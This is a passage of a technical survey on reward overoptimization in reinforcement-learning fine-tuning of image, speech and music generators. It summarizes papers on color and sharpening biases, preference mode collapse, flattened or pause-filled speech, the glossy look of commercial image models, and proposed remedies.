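The faults that a reward encourages are clearest in color. According to *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference*, HPSv2 favors reddish tones, PickScore favors purple images and ImageReward favors overexposed areas. CLIP similarity favors underexposure, which may be why adding it to HPSv2.1 made DanceGRPO's images look more natural.

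In the *Pref-GRPO* runs described earlier, the same generator drifted toward oversaturated images when trained with HPSv2 and toward dark images when trained with UnifiedReward. This suggests that the reward models caused the drift, since the sampler or the optimizer should have pushed both runs in the same direction.

### Sharpening and fine texture

Oversharpening is harder to blame on the reward alone. *Dual-Grained Policy Optimization for Hallucination Reduction in Flow-Based RL* (Tan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured it on FLUX.1-dev after training on HPSv2.1. One measure was the variance of the Laplacian, a filter that compares each pixel with its neighbors and responds strongly to hard edges. Because the filter also responds to noise, the team had a vision-language judge grade unnatural sharpening, irrelevant details and grid patterns from 0 to 5, then averaged the three grades into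 an artifact score.

| Model | HPSv2.1 (training reward) | Laplacian variance | Artifact score |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.312 | 977 | 0.66 |
| DDPO | 0.313 | 3,895 | 1.87 |
| DDPO with DGPO | 0.324 | 1,028 | 0.70 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.353 | 5,348 | 2.04 |
| DanceGRPO with DGPO | 0.348 | 1,421 | 1.26 |

DDPO barely raised the reward, yet its images were almost as oversharpened as DanceGRPO's. DGPO, the team's own method, raised the reward nearly as much as DanceGRPO alone with far milder sharpening, so most of the sharpening was not needed to raise the reward.

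Tan and colleagues trace it to two features of the training method. DanceGRPO starts all the images in a group from the same noise, so they share a layout and differ mainly in fine detail, and the generator learns mostly about detail. Each update also moves the generator toward the random noise that happened to precede a high score, so the generator gradually learns some of that noise.

DGPO addresses the first problem by starting each image from separate noise in a quarter of the training rounds. For the second, it adds a penalty that keeps the model's early guess at the finished picture close to the guess an older version makes one step later. When DanceGRPO used separate starting noise throughout, CLIP similarity was higher (0.375 instead of 0.361), but the HPSv2.1 score reached only 0.326.

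Other work also suggests that the training method causes some artifacts. Wang and colleagues found horizontal and vertical stripes in DanceGRPO's images. Their fix to its clipping largely removed the stripes without changing the reward. The longer velocities that NormGuard penalizes also cause harsh edges.

Reports disagree about whether optimizing for PickScore makes images more textured or smoother. In *Coefficients-Preserving Sampling for Reinforcement Learning with Flow Matching* (2025), policy-gradient training on PickScore added texture, and the paper describes the excess detail as a way to "hack" the reward. *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference*, which trained with PickScore's gradient on the last denoising steps, instead attributes a preference for smooth images to PickScore. The difference in training methods may explain the disagreement.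 Given these conflicting results, an image's texture is a poor guide to which reward produced it.

### Plain scenes and what comes with them

An interesting background doesn't raise a detector's score, and extra objects can lower it. CLIP similarity can also be higher for sparse pictures because, as Ba and colleagues explained, detail that the prompt doesn't mention dilutes the match. When they trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo on CLIP similarity until it broke down, the model's LAION aesthetic score fell from 6.29 to 5.18. A measure of JPEG file size fell from 313 to 280, which suggests less detail. A smaller file size doesn't by itself show that something is wrong, though, because FLUX.1-dev had a smaller value (271) and a higher aesthetic score (6.44).

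In one run by Wang and colleagues that overoptimized a text-recognition reward, the lettering took up more and more of the picture until little else remained.

Simpler images can accompany a real gain in skill. Zhang and Liu (2026), in *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?*, compared Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium before and after Flow-GRPO training on GenEval. They made 32 images for each of 553 prompts not used in training. On prompts about spatial relations, such as a cup to the left of an umbrella, the share of correct images rose from 16 to 94 percent. The original model failed all 32 attempts on 31 of these prompts, and the trained model solved them 93 percent of the time on average. Choosing the best of many images from the original model couldn't have produced this gain.

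A version trained without the KL penalty was just as accurate but drew some subjects in a single pale style. For "a purple bear", the original model drew a toy, which the detector classified as a teddy bear and so counted as wrong. The model trained with the penalty kept drawing toys, while the one trained without it switched to the animal, which counted as correct. That switch earned reward, but the pale style was probably a side effect, since the two models were equally accurate overall. Zhang and Liu also expect images for the same prompt to become less varied as accuracy rises, because training steers many starting noises toward the few images that succeeded.

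### One generator, four rewards

*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, by Hong, Kao and colleagues, compares the faults that several rewards produce in the same generator. The team trained Janus-Pro-1B, a small open model that builds a picture from a sequence of discrete tokens instead of denoising it. Each run lasted about 3,000 steps and used one of four rewards:

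- the preference model HPS
- the object detector Grounding DINO
- ORM, a vision-language judge fine-tuned to check whether an image matches its prompt
- HPS and the detector together

The team tracked each run using eight scores. HPS, the LAION aesthetic score, PickScore and DeQA mainly measure appearance. The detector, ORM and VQAScore measure how well an image matches its prompt, and UnifiedReward measures both.

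Training on HPS raised HPS and the aesthetic score but lowered prompt matching, and the scores began to collapse soon after step 1,200. The images had vivid backgrounds and unrealistic, oversaturated color. Training on the detector or ORM raised whichever reward was used but lowered HPS, the aesthetic score and DeQA, and the images became simpler and more centered on the requested objects. The combined reward gave steadier, more moderate gains, but the images were still oversaturated. PickScore, VQAScore and UnifiedReward didn't rise consistently in any run. Janus-Pro doesn't use denoising, so its saturated color is further evidence that HPS itself encourages oversaturation.

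All four runs also produced structural faults, including bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head. To test whether existing scorers detect such faults, Hong's team assembled 202 pairs of images. Both images in a pair came from the same prompt, but only one had visible artifacts.

| Scorer | Clean image higher | Tie | Flawed image higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
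| MANIQA | 80 | 0 | 122 | 0.39 |
| LAION aesthetic score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 |
| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 98 | 0.51 |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 0.65 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 0.80 |

Accuracy counts a tie as half correct. If the pairs are independent, random guessing would pick the clean image between about 87 and 115 times. HPS and DeQA fall within this range, so they show no sign of detecting the faults. The aesthetic score and MANIQA, a model that predicts technical quality, fall below it and tend to score the flawed image higher, perhaps because of some other feature those images share.

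The detector and ORM fail differently. Most of their results were ties, but when the detector gave different scores, it was right 78 percent of the time. The detector usually misses structural faults but rarely rewards them.

The earlier Flow-GRPO, DenseGRPO and Direct-Align tests measured image quality with DeQA, which can miss distorted limbs and objects. Their quality scores could therefore be high even if the images had these defects.

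There is weaker evidence that reward training creates structural faults rather than leaving existing ones in place. Hong's team used EvalAlign, an automatic benchmark, to measure how faithfully images depict real things. The original 1B model scored 0.76, and the four reward-trained versions scored between 0.76 and 0.78. On another benchmark, WISE, GPT-4o graded realism, and training on each of the four rewards improved the 1B model's score. The larger Janus-Pro-7B started with higher realism, and HPS training lowered its score from 0.55 to 0.47, although garish color may account for some of that drop.

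### Penalizing artifacts directly

ArtifactReward, the remedy that Hong's team propose, asks the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B whether an image contains unrealistic artifacts. The reward is the probability of "no", relative to "yes" and "no" combined:

r = p_no / (p_yes + p_no)

The team improved the judge's instructions using about 200 labeled images, without retraining the judge itself. In each round, a program collects the judge's mistakes, generates revised instructions from them and keeps the versions that best fit the labels. The final instructions mention lighting, object placement and blending errors, and tell the judge to ignore deliberate artistic styles. The paper doesn't state whether these images were kept separate from the 202 test pairs, so the accuracy of 0.80 may be too high.

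Adding ArtifactReward to HPS training raised the 1B model's realism on WISE from 0.45 to 0.58 but lowered its aesthetic grade from 0.61 to 0.55, probably because the colors became less vivid. With the detector as the main reward, realism rose from 0.41 to 0.56 and the aesthetic grade from 0.44 to 0.51. The aesthetic grade fell only in the runs that included HPS. On the 7B model, adding ArtifactReward to HPS raised realism to 0.66, well above the original.

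These benchmarks rely on automatic judges, which may share blind spots with the judge used in training. ArtifactReward is also a proxy that a generator could exploit, for example by drawing simple scenes that leave little room for errors. Prompt matching on WISE didn't fall in the 1B runs, so this exploitation hadn't become a serious problem by the end of training.

### Preference mode collapse

Some overoptimized images look fine individually, and the fault appears only when a person views many together. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, call this preference mode collapse: the generator converges on a narrow range of high-scoring outputs, such as one style or constant overexposure. Their benchmark, DivGenBench, has 800 prompts for each of four qualities:

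- **Faces:** the average cosine similarity between face-recognition vectors, where lower means more varied.
- **Style:** an estimate of how much of a collection of real paintings the generated images cover, relative to other real paintings.
- **Layout:** one minus the average overlap between object positions in images from the same prompt.
- **Tone:** the sum of the standard deviations of saturation, brightness and contrast across images.

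Most of the benchmark's prompts specify what should vary, for example by asking for a Rococo painting or a desaturated photograph. Apart from layout, the benchmark therefore measures whether a generator can still follow varied requests. The collapse under aesthetic scores described earlier also occurred across different prompts. However, a model could do well on this benchmark and still produce nearly the same image when a user enters the same prompt twice.

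The team's remedy, D²-Align, changes the prompt's vector inside the reward model. Like CLIP, HPSv2.1 compares an image's vector with the prompt's vector, here called e. Chen and colleagues noticed that adding the word "realistic" to a prompt lowered the score of a glossy image. Instead of choosing words by hand, they learn one vector b for all prompts and compute

ẽ = e₋ + ω · (e₊ − e₋)

where e₊ and e₋ are e + b and e − b, each rescaled to length 1. With ω = 1.5, and ignoring the rescaling, this equals e + 2b.

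Training first adjusts b, with the generator fixed, to raise the corrected score of the generator's own images. It then fixes b and fine-tunes the generator on the corrected reward. The team describes this as removing the reward model's bias. But b can also be read as pointing toward the average image of the original generator, so that the corrected reward includes a bonus for staying close to it.

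The table compares versions of FLUX.1-dev. All used HPSv2.1 alone as the reward except where noted.

| Model | HPSv2.1 | Face similarity (lower is better) | Style | Layout | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.361 | 0.348 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.367 | 0.391 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 |
| Flow-GRPO, with CLIP similarity added | 0.343 | 0.276 | 0.133 | 0.506 | 0.316 |
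| D²-Align | 0.343 | 0.251 | 0.253 | 0.636 | 0.412 |
| DanceGRPO with the corrected reward | 0.319 | 0.278 | 0.205 | 0.604 | 0.437 |

Flow-GRPO lost three-quarters of the original model's style coverage. D²-Align was more varied than the original on all four measures, and more varied than the Flow-GRPO model with the same HPSv2.1 score. However, the training methods differ greatly. D²-Align fine-tuned the generator for 20 steps by reward backpropagation, while the other two methods ran for 300.

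The last row isolates the correction better because it keeps DanceGRPO's training settings. Variety recovered, and GenEval rose from 0.52 to 0.64, close to the original 0.66. But the gain in HPSv2.1 shrank from 0.051 to 0.009, so some of the benefit may come from optimizing the original reward less.

Human judgments support the main result. Twenty people compared images from the original model, DanceGRPO, Flow-GRPO, SRPO and D²-Align for 100 prompts, and chose D²-Align's as the best overall 48 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent expected by chance. In a separate study, they chose D²-Align for variety of tone 34 percent of the time, the original model 27 percent, DanceGRPO 10 percent and Flow-GRPO 8 percent.

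## Speech synthesis and music generation

In speech synthesis, the developer knows the correct words in advance, so a program can check whether the generated speech matches them, much as text recognition checks lettering in a picture. Checking whether the speech sounds natural is harder, and music has no correct output to compare against.

Most recent speech generators and many music generators use a language model to produce a sequence of tokens, each representing a fraction of a second of sound. Other networks then turn the tokens into audio. Policy-gradient training is simple for these systems because the language model directly computes the probability of every token.

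### What the rewards measure

| Reward | What it measures | A way to raise it without sounding better |
|---|---|---|
| Word error rate | Mistakes in a speech recognizer's transcript | Speak slowly, flatly and in a standard accent |
| Speaker similarity | Cosine between voice vectors of the output and a reference clip | Copy the clip's delivery and background sound |
| Predicted listener rating | A network's estimate of the mean opinion score (MOS), usually from 1 to 5 | Make a clean sound, whatever the words |
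| Text-audio similarity | Cosine between vectors of the prompt and the audio | Repeat one passage that fits the prompt |
| Learned music preference | A model of which clip listeners would choose | Exaggerate popular features and neglect the prompt |

The word error rate is (S + D + I) / N, where S, D and I count the substituted, missing and extra words in a speech recognizer's transcript and N is the number of words in the requested text. For languages such as Chinese, developers count characters instead. Recognizers are most accurate on plain speech. In *CosyVoice 3*, a paper on a speech generator from Alibaba, Du, Gao and colleagues (2025) report an error rate of 10.0 percent on real expressive recordings and 9.4 percent on speech from the generator's predecessor. They attribute such results to the recognizer's bias toward standard pronunciation.

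Synthetic speech can also score higher than real speech on speaker similarity. In *Seed-TTS* (2024), ByteDance's generator scored 0.762 in English before any reinforcement learning, while real recordings of the same speakers scored 0.730. This is probably because people's style and surroundings change between recordings, while the generator reproduced those of the reference clip.

CLAP is the audio counterpart of CLIP, and MuLan is a similar model for music. *MusicRL* (Cideron, Girgin and colleagues, 2024) used MuLan as a reward, averaging its scores over three ten-second segments of each piece. This favors repeating the best-scoring segment, just as averaging an image reward over video frames favors repetition between frames.

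*SymphonyGen* (2026) rewards orchestral pieces for similarity to the average vector of a few reference tracks. Because every piece has the same target, the reward favors moving all outputs toward one point, as the LAION aesthetic predictor does.

### Fewer errors, flatter speech

*Seed-TTS* used a policy gradient to reward low error rates and high speaker similarity. The error rate fell from 2.25 to 1.95 percent in English and from 1.12 to 1.00 percent in Chinese. Listeners preferred the tuned model in 44 percent of comparisons and the original in 31 percent, with the rest tied. The average preference was 0.14 on a scale from −2 to 2, a small gain but above the 0.1 threshold below which *Seed-TTS* treats differences as insignificant.

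The team also saw reward hacking. The model tended to lower its error rate by speaking more slowly and clearly, which made it sound less natural. They don't report how much it slowed down. They say that balancing error rate and naturalness took careful tuning.

Shin, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *No Verifiable Reward for Prosody*, measured a much larger loss. Prosody is the pitch, rhythm and phrasing of speech. They trained a Korean call-center voice with GRPO, the group-relative method, using rewards based on character errors and a likelihood score. Separately, they used DPO on 200 new human choices per round. Twenty-seven people then cast 596 votes on which of two recordings had more natural pitch and flow.

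| Model | Character error rate | Listener rating (Elo) |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference or reward training | 2.90% | 1150 |
| GRPO | 2.20% | 754 |
| GRPO with speaker similarity added | 42.63% | 879 |
| DPO, round 1 | 5.80% | 1097 |
| DPO, round 2 | 3.60% | 1190 |
| DPO, round 3 | 3.30% | 1064 |

The GRPO model made the fewest errors but received the lowest listener rating. Its rating was 396 points below the original model's, which means listeners would prefer it only about 9 percent of the time. Its pitch also varied less, which is consistent with the low rating. This is one of the clearest cases of overoptimization in any medium, because people compared the models before and after training, and their ratings fell while the proxy reward rose.

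The evidence for DPO as a remedy is weaker. The best of three rounds beat the original by 40 points, which corresponds to an expected win rate of 56 percent, and the other two scored below the original. With about 130 votes per system, a 40-point difference could easily be due to chance.

### CosyVoice 3's differentiable reward

*CosyVoice 2* (2024) used error rates and speaker similarity to choose winning and losing samples for DPO, which meant synthesizing audio repeatedly. CosyVoice 3 avoids this with differentiable reward optimization, or DiffRO, a form of reward backpropagation. A separate network reads the speech tokens and predicts the text. The reward for each piece of text yₙ is

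log P(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁, speech tokens)

Choosing a token is a discrete step, which normally blocks the gradient. DiffRO uses Gumbel-softmax to replace the choice with a weighted blend of tokens, so the gradient can reach the language model. A KL penalty at each token limits how much the model changes. The reward is computed without the finished audio, so it doesn't account for faults that arise when later networks turn the tokens into sound.

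On the 0.5-billion-parameter model, DiffRO cut the Korean error rate from 12.8 to 4.0 percent, a reduction that listeners would probably notice. The larger model's English error rate fell from 2.21 to 1.45 percent on the Seed-TTS test, where real recordings score 2.14. Speaker similarity fell from 0.720 to 0.695, which Du and colleagues take as a sign that "hacking" persists. Adding an emotion recognizer as a reward made the intended emotion easier for a classifier to identify but could harm pronunciation. Their listening test compared different versions and sizes of CosyVoice, not the same model with and without DiffRO, so it doesn't show whether people heard an improvement from DiffRO.

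More recent systems have surpassed the scores of real speech by a wider margin. *Tenlai-TTS 2.0* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning lowered its English error rate on the same test from 1.27 to 1.08 percent, about half the rate for real recordings. Its speaker similarity rose from 0.744 to 0.766. Speech with so few errors may be easier to understand, but reducing errors further no longer makes the speech more like a human's. *JoyAI-Voice 2.0* (2026) reports that late in training, the recognizer's reward fluctuates and becomes less informative, while speaker similarity still gives useful feedback.

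### Clicks and long pauses

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *RRPO*, found more obvious exploits when they used DiffRO to make speech emotional. The generator learned to add mouth clicks and harsh bursts on consonants such as "p" and "t", which raised the emotion recognizer's score. Twenty listeners rated 50 recordings from each model on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Model | Emotion | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|
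| CosyVoice 2 | 3.27 | 3.65 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3.52 | 3.72 |
| DiffRO | 3.65 | 3.61 |
| RRPO | 3.78 | 3.81 |

DiffRO's speech sounded more emotional than the supervised model's but less natural, although the margins of error for naturalness overlap. RRPO, the team's remedy, retrains the emotion recognizer before using it as a reward. The retraining softens the labels, mixes pieces of different recordings and adds small perturbations chosen to make the recognizer err. The recognizer's accuracy on one test set rose from 64 to 82 percent. Part of the benefit may come from the 10,000 labeled recordings used for retraining.

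Han, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Imitation Learning for Elder-Facing Speech Synthesis*, trained a Cantonese voice to speak the way health professionals speak to older adults. Their reward model learned to distinguish the professionals' recordings from ordinary speech. The professionals spoke slowly, and GRPO exaggerated this. Silence per recording rose from 5.4 seconds, the same as in the professionals' recordings, to 11.5 seconds. The average rating from eight listeners aged 66 to 83 fell from 3.55 to 2.70.

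This run already had a KL penalty and a second reward for pronunciation. Han's team combined the two rewards with a harmonic mean, which stays low if either reward is low. Rewards of 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary mean of 0.5 but a harmonic mean of 0.18. Shin's team also used a harmonic mean in their GRPO runs. The harmonic mean discourages trading one measured quality for another, but it can't prevent a decline in a quality that no reward measures or correct a reward that favors too many pauses.

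Han's remedy was to keep updating the reward model, as CoRe does for video. Each update added the generator's recent outputs to the reward model's training data, ranked below the professionals' recordings. After five rounds, silence was back to 6.0 seconds and the rating to 3.54, so the updates had repaired the damage but not improved on the supervised model. A further stage with 5,000 new sentences raised the rating to a promising 3.78, but each system's rating is based on only ten recordings.

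*Mitigating Hallucinations in LM-Based TTS Models via Distribution Alignment Using GFlowNets* (2025) describes reward hacking in which the speech became abruptly shorter and stopped early. In contrast, when Shin's team added speaker similarity to their reward, the similarity score rose, but many recordings continued after the text was finished.

### Predicted ratings as a reward

*DLPO* (Chen, Byun and colleagues, 2024) uses WaveGrad 2, a diffusion model that generates the sound wave directly. The reward is UTMOS, which predicts listener ratings, and another predictor, NISQA, is used for cross-reward evaluation. Plain DDPO made the speech noisy and lowered UTMOS from 2.90 to 2.69. Because UTMOS was the training reward, this drop was a failure to optimize rather than overoptimization.

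DLPO subtracts the denoising loss from the reward, which discourages the model from losing its ability to remove noise. It raised UTMOS to 3.65 and NISQA from 3.74 to 4.02, while a DPOK-style KL penalty reached only 3.18 on UTMOS and 3.76 on NISQA. Eleven listeners compared 20 pairs of recordings and preferred DLPO 67 percent of the time and the original model 14 percent. The DLPO recordings came from an earlier version of the method, so the test supports the approach but not these exact scores.

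### Combining rewards for speech

Developers now commonly combine several speech rewards. *TTS-1 Technical Report* (2025) uses a weighted sum of word accuracy, speaker similarity and a predicted rating. In a weighted sum, a close voice match can offset a wrong word. If a sample is one standard deviation below its group's average on word accuracy and two above on speaker similarity, its total is positive with equal weights, so training reinforces the mistake.

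*AuK Technical Report* (2026) prevents this by standardizing similarity only among samples with no word errors, not counting confusions between Chinese words that sound alike. *Evaluating and Rewarding LALMs for Expressive Role-Play TTS via Mean Continuation Log-Probability* (2026) sets the whole reward to zero if the error rate passes a threshold, to avoid teaching the model "expressive gibberish". *M5-TTS* (2026) adds a separate reward for pauses. It also traces each character error to the tokens that caused it, so that one mistake doesn't penalize the whole sentence.

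*FlowTTS-GRPO* (2026) reports that speaker similarity rose from 0.830 to 0.859 on one speaker model and from 0.777 to 0.804 on another, and concludes that training had not hacked the reward. The result makes it unlikely that the gain depended on a quirk of one model. But both models could give higher scores to speech that copies the reference clip's background, so the test doesn't rule out a shared error.

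### Music

Cideron's team fine-tuned MusicLM, a Google text-to-music model, with a KL-regularized policy gradient and three rewards: the MuLan score, a predicted rating of sound quality, and a model of user preferences. For the preference model, they collected 300,000 choices from users who had listened to two clips made from their own prompt. The model predicted only 60 percent of held-out choices correctly. When the researchers judged 156 pairs themselves, they also agreed with the users 60 percent of the time, so much of the model's error probably reflects differences in taste.

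Experienced listeners then compared the models on 101 prompts, with three people judging each pair. Excluding ties, they preferred the model trained on MuLan and sound quality over the original in 83 percent of comparisons. The figure was 74 percent for the model trained on user preferences and 87 percent for a model trained on MuLan and quality first and user preferences afterward. A reward that is right only 60 percent of the time can therefore improve a generator considerably.

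Longer training caused overoptimization. With sound quality as the only reward, the user-preference score began to fall after 10,000 updates. With the preference reward, overoptimization began in fewer than 2,000 updates, and training too far sharply reduced the MuLan score, which measures how well the music matches the prompt. This is likely because the preference model was about as accurate without the prompt as with it. Cideron and colleagues chose checkpoints for the listening test partly by ear and from before these declines became serious, so people never rated the overoptimized versions.

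Recent work on songs uses more specialized rewards. *WanSong v1.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes separate human-preference models for musicality, lyric accuracy and prompt adherence, which guide both DPO and ReFL. *MuseCritic* (2026) uses a reward model that writes a critique before scoring a song. Training with GRPO on these scores raised all nine measures on two automatic benchmarks, by at most 0.15 points. Production complexity rose the most, but more complex production doesn't necessarily make a song better.

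*Towards Hallucination-Free Music* (2025) omits GRPO's division by the standard deviation because most songs in a group earn nearly the same reward, and dividing by the small standard deviation of these rewards would amplify noise.

### How the failures compare with those for images

Several of these failures closely resemble failures in image models. Flattened pitch resembles the convergence on one style, and mouth clicks resemble the textures that raise an image reward. None of the listening tests described here checked whether repeated outputs for the same text or prompt had become more alike, so there is less evidence on variety than there is for images.

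Timing faults are more specific to sound, because an image generator normally fills a canvas of fixed size, while a token-based speech generator also controls how long pauses last and when the speech ends. Videos without motion are the closest visual equivalent.

For speech, developers can also score real recordings of the same text, which gives them a reference point that most image rewards lack. They could stop rewarding a sample once it matches that score, as CoRe does with real videos. This would remove the incentive to push error rates far below those of human speakers, but it wouldn't restore expression that the reward doesn't measure.

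## Whether the glossy look of commercial generators comes from overoptimization

The clearest cases of overoptimization come from comparing one model before and after reward training. Users of a commercial image generator see only the finished product, so it is harder to tell what caused its faults. The most familiar complaint is about a glossy look that products from different companies share.

### The look and how easily people spot it

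The blog post *The Rise of Opinionated Models* (2025) describes images from Midjourney, Google and OpenAI as shiny and bright, with waxy skin and too much background blur. ByteDance's *Seedream 3.0 Technical Report* (2025) says text-to-image models have long been criticized for overly smooth, oily skin. In *RealGen*, Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2025) note a warm, yellow-green cast in pictures from OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.

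Composition is regular too. *Why does AI art look like that* (2025) shows the pixel-by-pixel average of many Midjourney images. The top third of this average is blue around the edges, which reflects the photographer's rule of thirds. The average of real photographs lacks this pattern. *RAISE* (2025) tried to predict people's ratings of an image's realism from 55 simple measures of properties such as color and fine detail. A decision tree, which applies a series of thresholds to these measures, predicted the ratings reasonably well.

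How well people recognize AI-generated images depends heavily on which images they see. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, report that 1,667 adults sorted real portraits from AI-generated ones with 85 percent accuracy. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, found that 165 people were only 54 percent accurate in a test using Midjourney images selected to be difficult. *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025) concludes that realism depends partly on the effort people put into prompts and selection. The glossy look therefore seems to be a default that careful users can avoid. Neither accuracy figure measures the effect of gloss alone, because viewers may also notice odd hands or backgrounds.

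The look may be fading as well. Scientific American describes sheen and impossibly smooth skin as marks of older models.

### What each explanation predicts

Reward training is only one possible cause of the glossy look, and several causes could operate together. Another possible cause is distillation, which trains a faster model to imitate a slower one. One form, guidance distillation, builds the effect of classifier-free guidance into the model, so each step needs one estimate instead of two.

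| Possible cause | What it predicts that the others don't |
|---|---|
| Reward or preference tuning | The look grows during this stage and changes with the reward |
| Training data filtered by aesthetic score | The look is there after pretraining and weakens with unfiltered data |
| Strong classifier-free guidance | Lowering the guidance weight removes the look at once |
| Distillation | The faster model has the look, but the one it imitates doesn't |
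| Training on synthetic images | The model copies the tint or texture of the generator that made them |
| Automatic prompt rewriting | The look disappears when the generator receives the user's exact words |
| Deliberate house style | The developer's instructions to curators or annotators ask for the look |

Reward tuning can produce part of the look. Clark and colleagues found that tuning on HPSv2 made images more colorful and less photographic. Pan and colleagues saw realism fall as the reward rose when they trained an open 4-billion-parameter model on PickScore without their penalty on long velocities. Between updates 160 and 200, PickScore rose from 0.898 to 0.905, while a detector's realism score, which is higher for images that resemble photographs, fell from 0.259 to 0.240. A vision-language judge's quality grade hardly changed, going from 6.08 to 6.05 out of 10, so images can become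 less photographic without looking worse to a general judge.

When the team ran the model from update 200 with 4 denoising steps instead of 28, its realism score fell further, to 0.189. Products that use fewer steps to save time could therefore produce glossier images, although this test used the same weights throughout and no distillation.

### FLUX.1 and FLUX.1 Krea

FLUX.1 offers the most informative public comparison. The lead researcher on Krea's image model, Krea-1, said on Hacker News that the "AI look" was the biggest complaint about the FLUX.1 series. Black Forest Labs, which develops FLUX, worked with Krea on a new version and released it in July 2025. The announcement, Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]*, presents it as overcoming the oversaturated look.

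Krea started from flux-dev-raw, an earlier, guidance-distilled checkpoint that Black Forest Labs supplied. According to *BFL & Krea Release Major Open-Source Image Model Focused on Ultra-Realistic Details*, a second-hand summary of Krea's account, this checkpoint produced very diverse images without the AI look, but their quality was well below the best models'. If the description is right, pretraining and guidance distillation were not enough to give FLUX its gloss, which suggests that the gloss came from a later stage.

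That later stage doesn't have to have this effect. Krea also used preference tuning, after supervised training on hand-picked photographs and synthetic images from Krea-1. Krea says the difference was that its annotators followed a clear artistic direction instead of supplying a broad average of tastes. However, Black Forest Labs didn't explain in its announcement how it tuned FLUX.1-dev, the version people complained about, so the comparison doesn't show which step added the gloss.

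Krea also blames filtering with the LAION aesthetic predictor, which it found biased toward women, blurry backgrounds, soft textures and bright images. This fits the predictor's known biases, but filtering alone doesn't seem enough to explain the glossy look. The developers of Stable Diffusion v1 used the same predictor to choose training images, and Krea says early image models had a messy, genuine look and more varied styles. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) compared 13,200 faces from Stable Diffusion 2.1 with as many from version 3.5 Medium, and found a narrower range of appearance in the newer model, which also had stronger data filtering. The two models differ in many other ways, so the cause remains uncertain.

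In the Hacker News discussion, the Krea researcher compared FLUX's plastic texture and ChatGPT's yellowish images to reward hacking in language models. In the same comment, the researcher suggested that developers might accept the look because a model that has "collapsed" onto a narrow range of outputs gets anatomy and structure right more easily. On this view, developers could be accepting gloss in exchange for fewer malformed hands, even if no reward favors gloss itself.

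### Rewarding images that pass for photographs

If the reward causes the glossy look, a reward for realism should reduce it. Ye and colleagues tested this on FLUX.1-dev by rewarding images that AI-image detectors misclassified as photographs. One detector, a vision-language model, checks for visible signs such as greasy skin and unnatural blur, and another checks for abnormal noise and frequency patterns. A third reward, CLIP similarity, keeps the image close to the prompt. They trained the model with a form of Flow-GRPO that standardizes each reward before adding them up.

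Ye's team tested realism with a detector that hadn't been used in training. They also gave GPT-5 pairs of images, one generated and one a real photograph for the same prompt, and had it choose the more realistic one. If GPT-5 couldn't tell them apart, the generated images would win 50 percent of the time.

| Model | Held-out detector's realism score | Wins against real photographs |
|---|---|---|
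| FLUX.1-dev | 14.9 | 12.6% |
| Trained on PickScore | 12.8 | 23.0% |
| Trained on HPSv2.1 | 11.5 | 19.1% |
| Trained on the detectors | 31.7 | 43.4% |
| FLUX.1 Krea | 18.4 | 37.6% |

The detector reward clearly helped, and some of the gain carried over to the unfamiliar detector. Part of the gain may come from the supervised training on real photographs that preceded the reinforcement learning. The Krea researcher had tried a similar idea with a small classifier but had little success, and found direct training on good photographs more reliable.

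The results for PickScore and HPSv2.1 are better than the paper's discussion suggests. Ye's team describe the images as cartoonish or artistic, with oily skin in portraits. But both tuned versions of FLUX.1-dev beat real photographs more often than the original did, although the detector's score fell slightly. FLUX.1-dev already had the glossy look, so the experiment shows that these preference rewards failed to remove it but not that they caused it.

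Images didn't need the gloss to get high preference scores either. The detector-trained model scored 31.87 on HPSv2.1, compared with 31.21 for FLUX.1-dev, and the two were almost equal on HPSv3. SRPO, which also made FLUX images far more realistic, scored only 29.66 on HPSv2.1 in the same test, although its developers had found no drop.

Ye's team also used the same detectors to train a language model to rewrite prompts. The model learned to mention flaws and imperfections and to add phrases such as "shot on iPhone". With rewriting, the win rate against real photographs rose from 43 to 50 percent. A product's hidden prompt rewriter could presumably make images look more polished instead.

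### Reward stages in product reports

Some developers now describe their reward training in enough detail to test these explanations. The most useful account is *Krea 2 Technical Report* by Lee, Millon and colleagues, which describes a model that Krea released in 2026. The team excluded AI-generated images from pretraining because even a small share of them biased the output, and used aesthetic scores only to discard extremely poor pictures.

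Even so, high saturation and texture problems were common in this model before any preference tuning, and supervised training on a small, hand-picked set of images reduced them. Reward tuning, synthetic pretraining images and heavy aesthetic filtering therefore don't explain the model's original saturation. Strong guidance is one remaining possible cause, since developers often rely on it to get presentable images from a base model.

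Preference tuning brought a different problem. DPO increases the gap between two changes in log-probability, one for the preferred image and one for the rejected image:

log(p(preferred) / p_ref(preferred)) − log(p(rejected) / p_ref(rejected))

If the first term falls by 1 and the second by 3, the gap still grows by 2, even though both images become less likely. Lee and colleagues observed this pattern, which pulled the model away from its pretraining distribution and eventually caused fine-grained artifacts. They modified DPO to limit it. Preference tuning can therefore produce harsh texture even when no annotator prefers it.

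The last stage of Krea's training combined four rewards in a GRPO-style method: aesthetics, prompt matching, text rendering, and a check for artifacts and faulty structure. The team added the artifact check after finding that rewarding only aesthetics and prompt matching led to extra fingers and malformed limbs that general judges missed.

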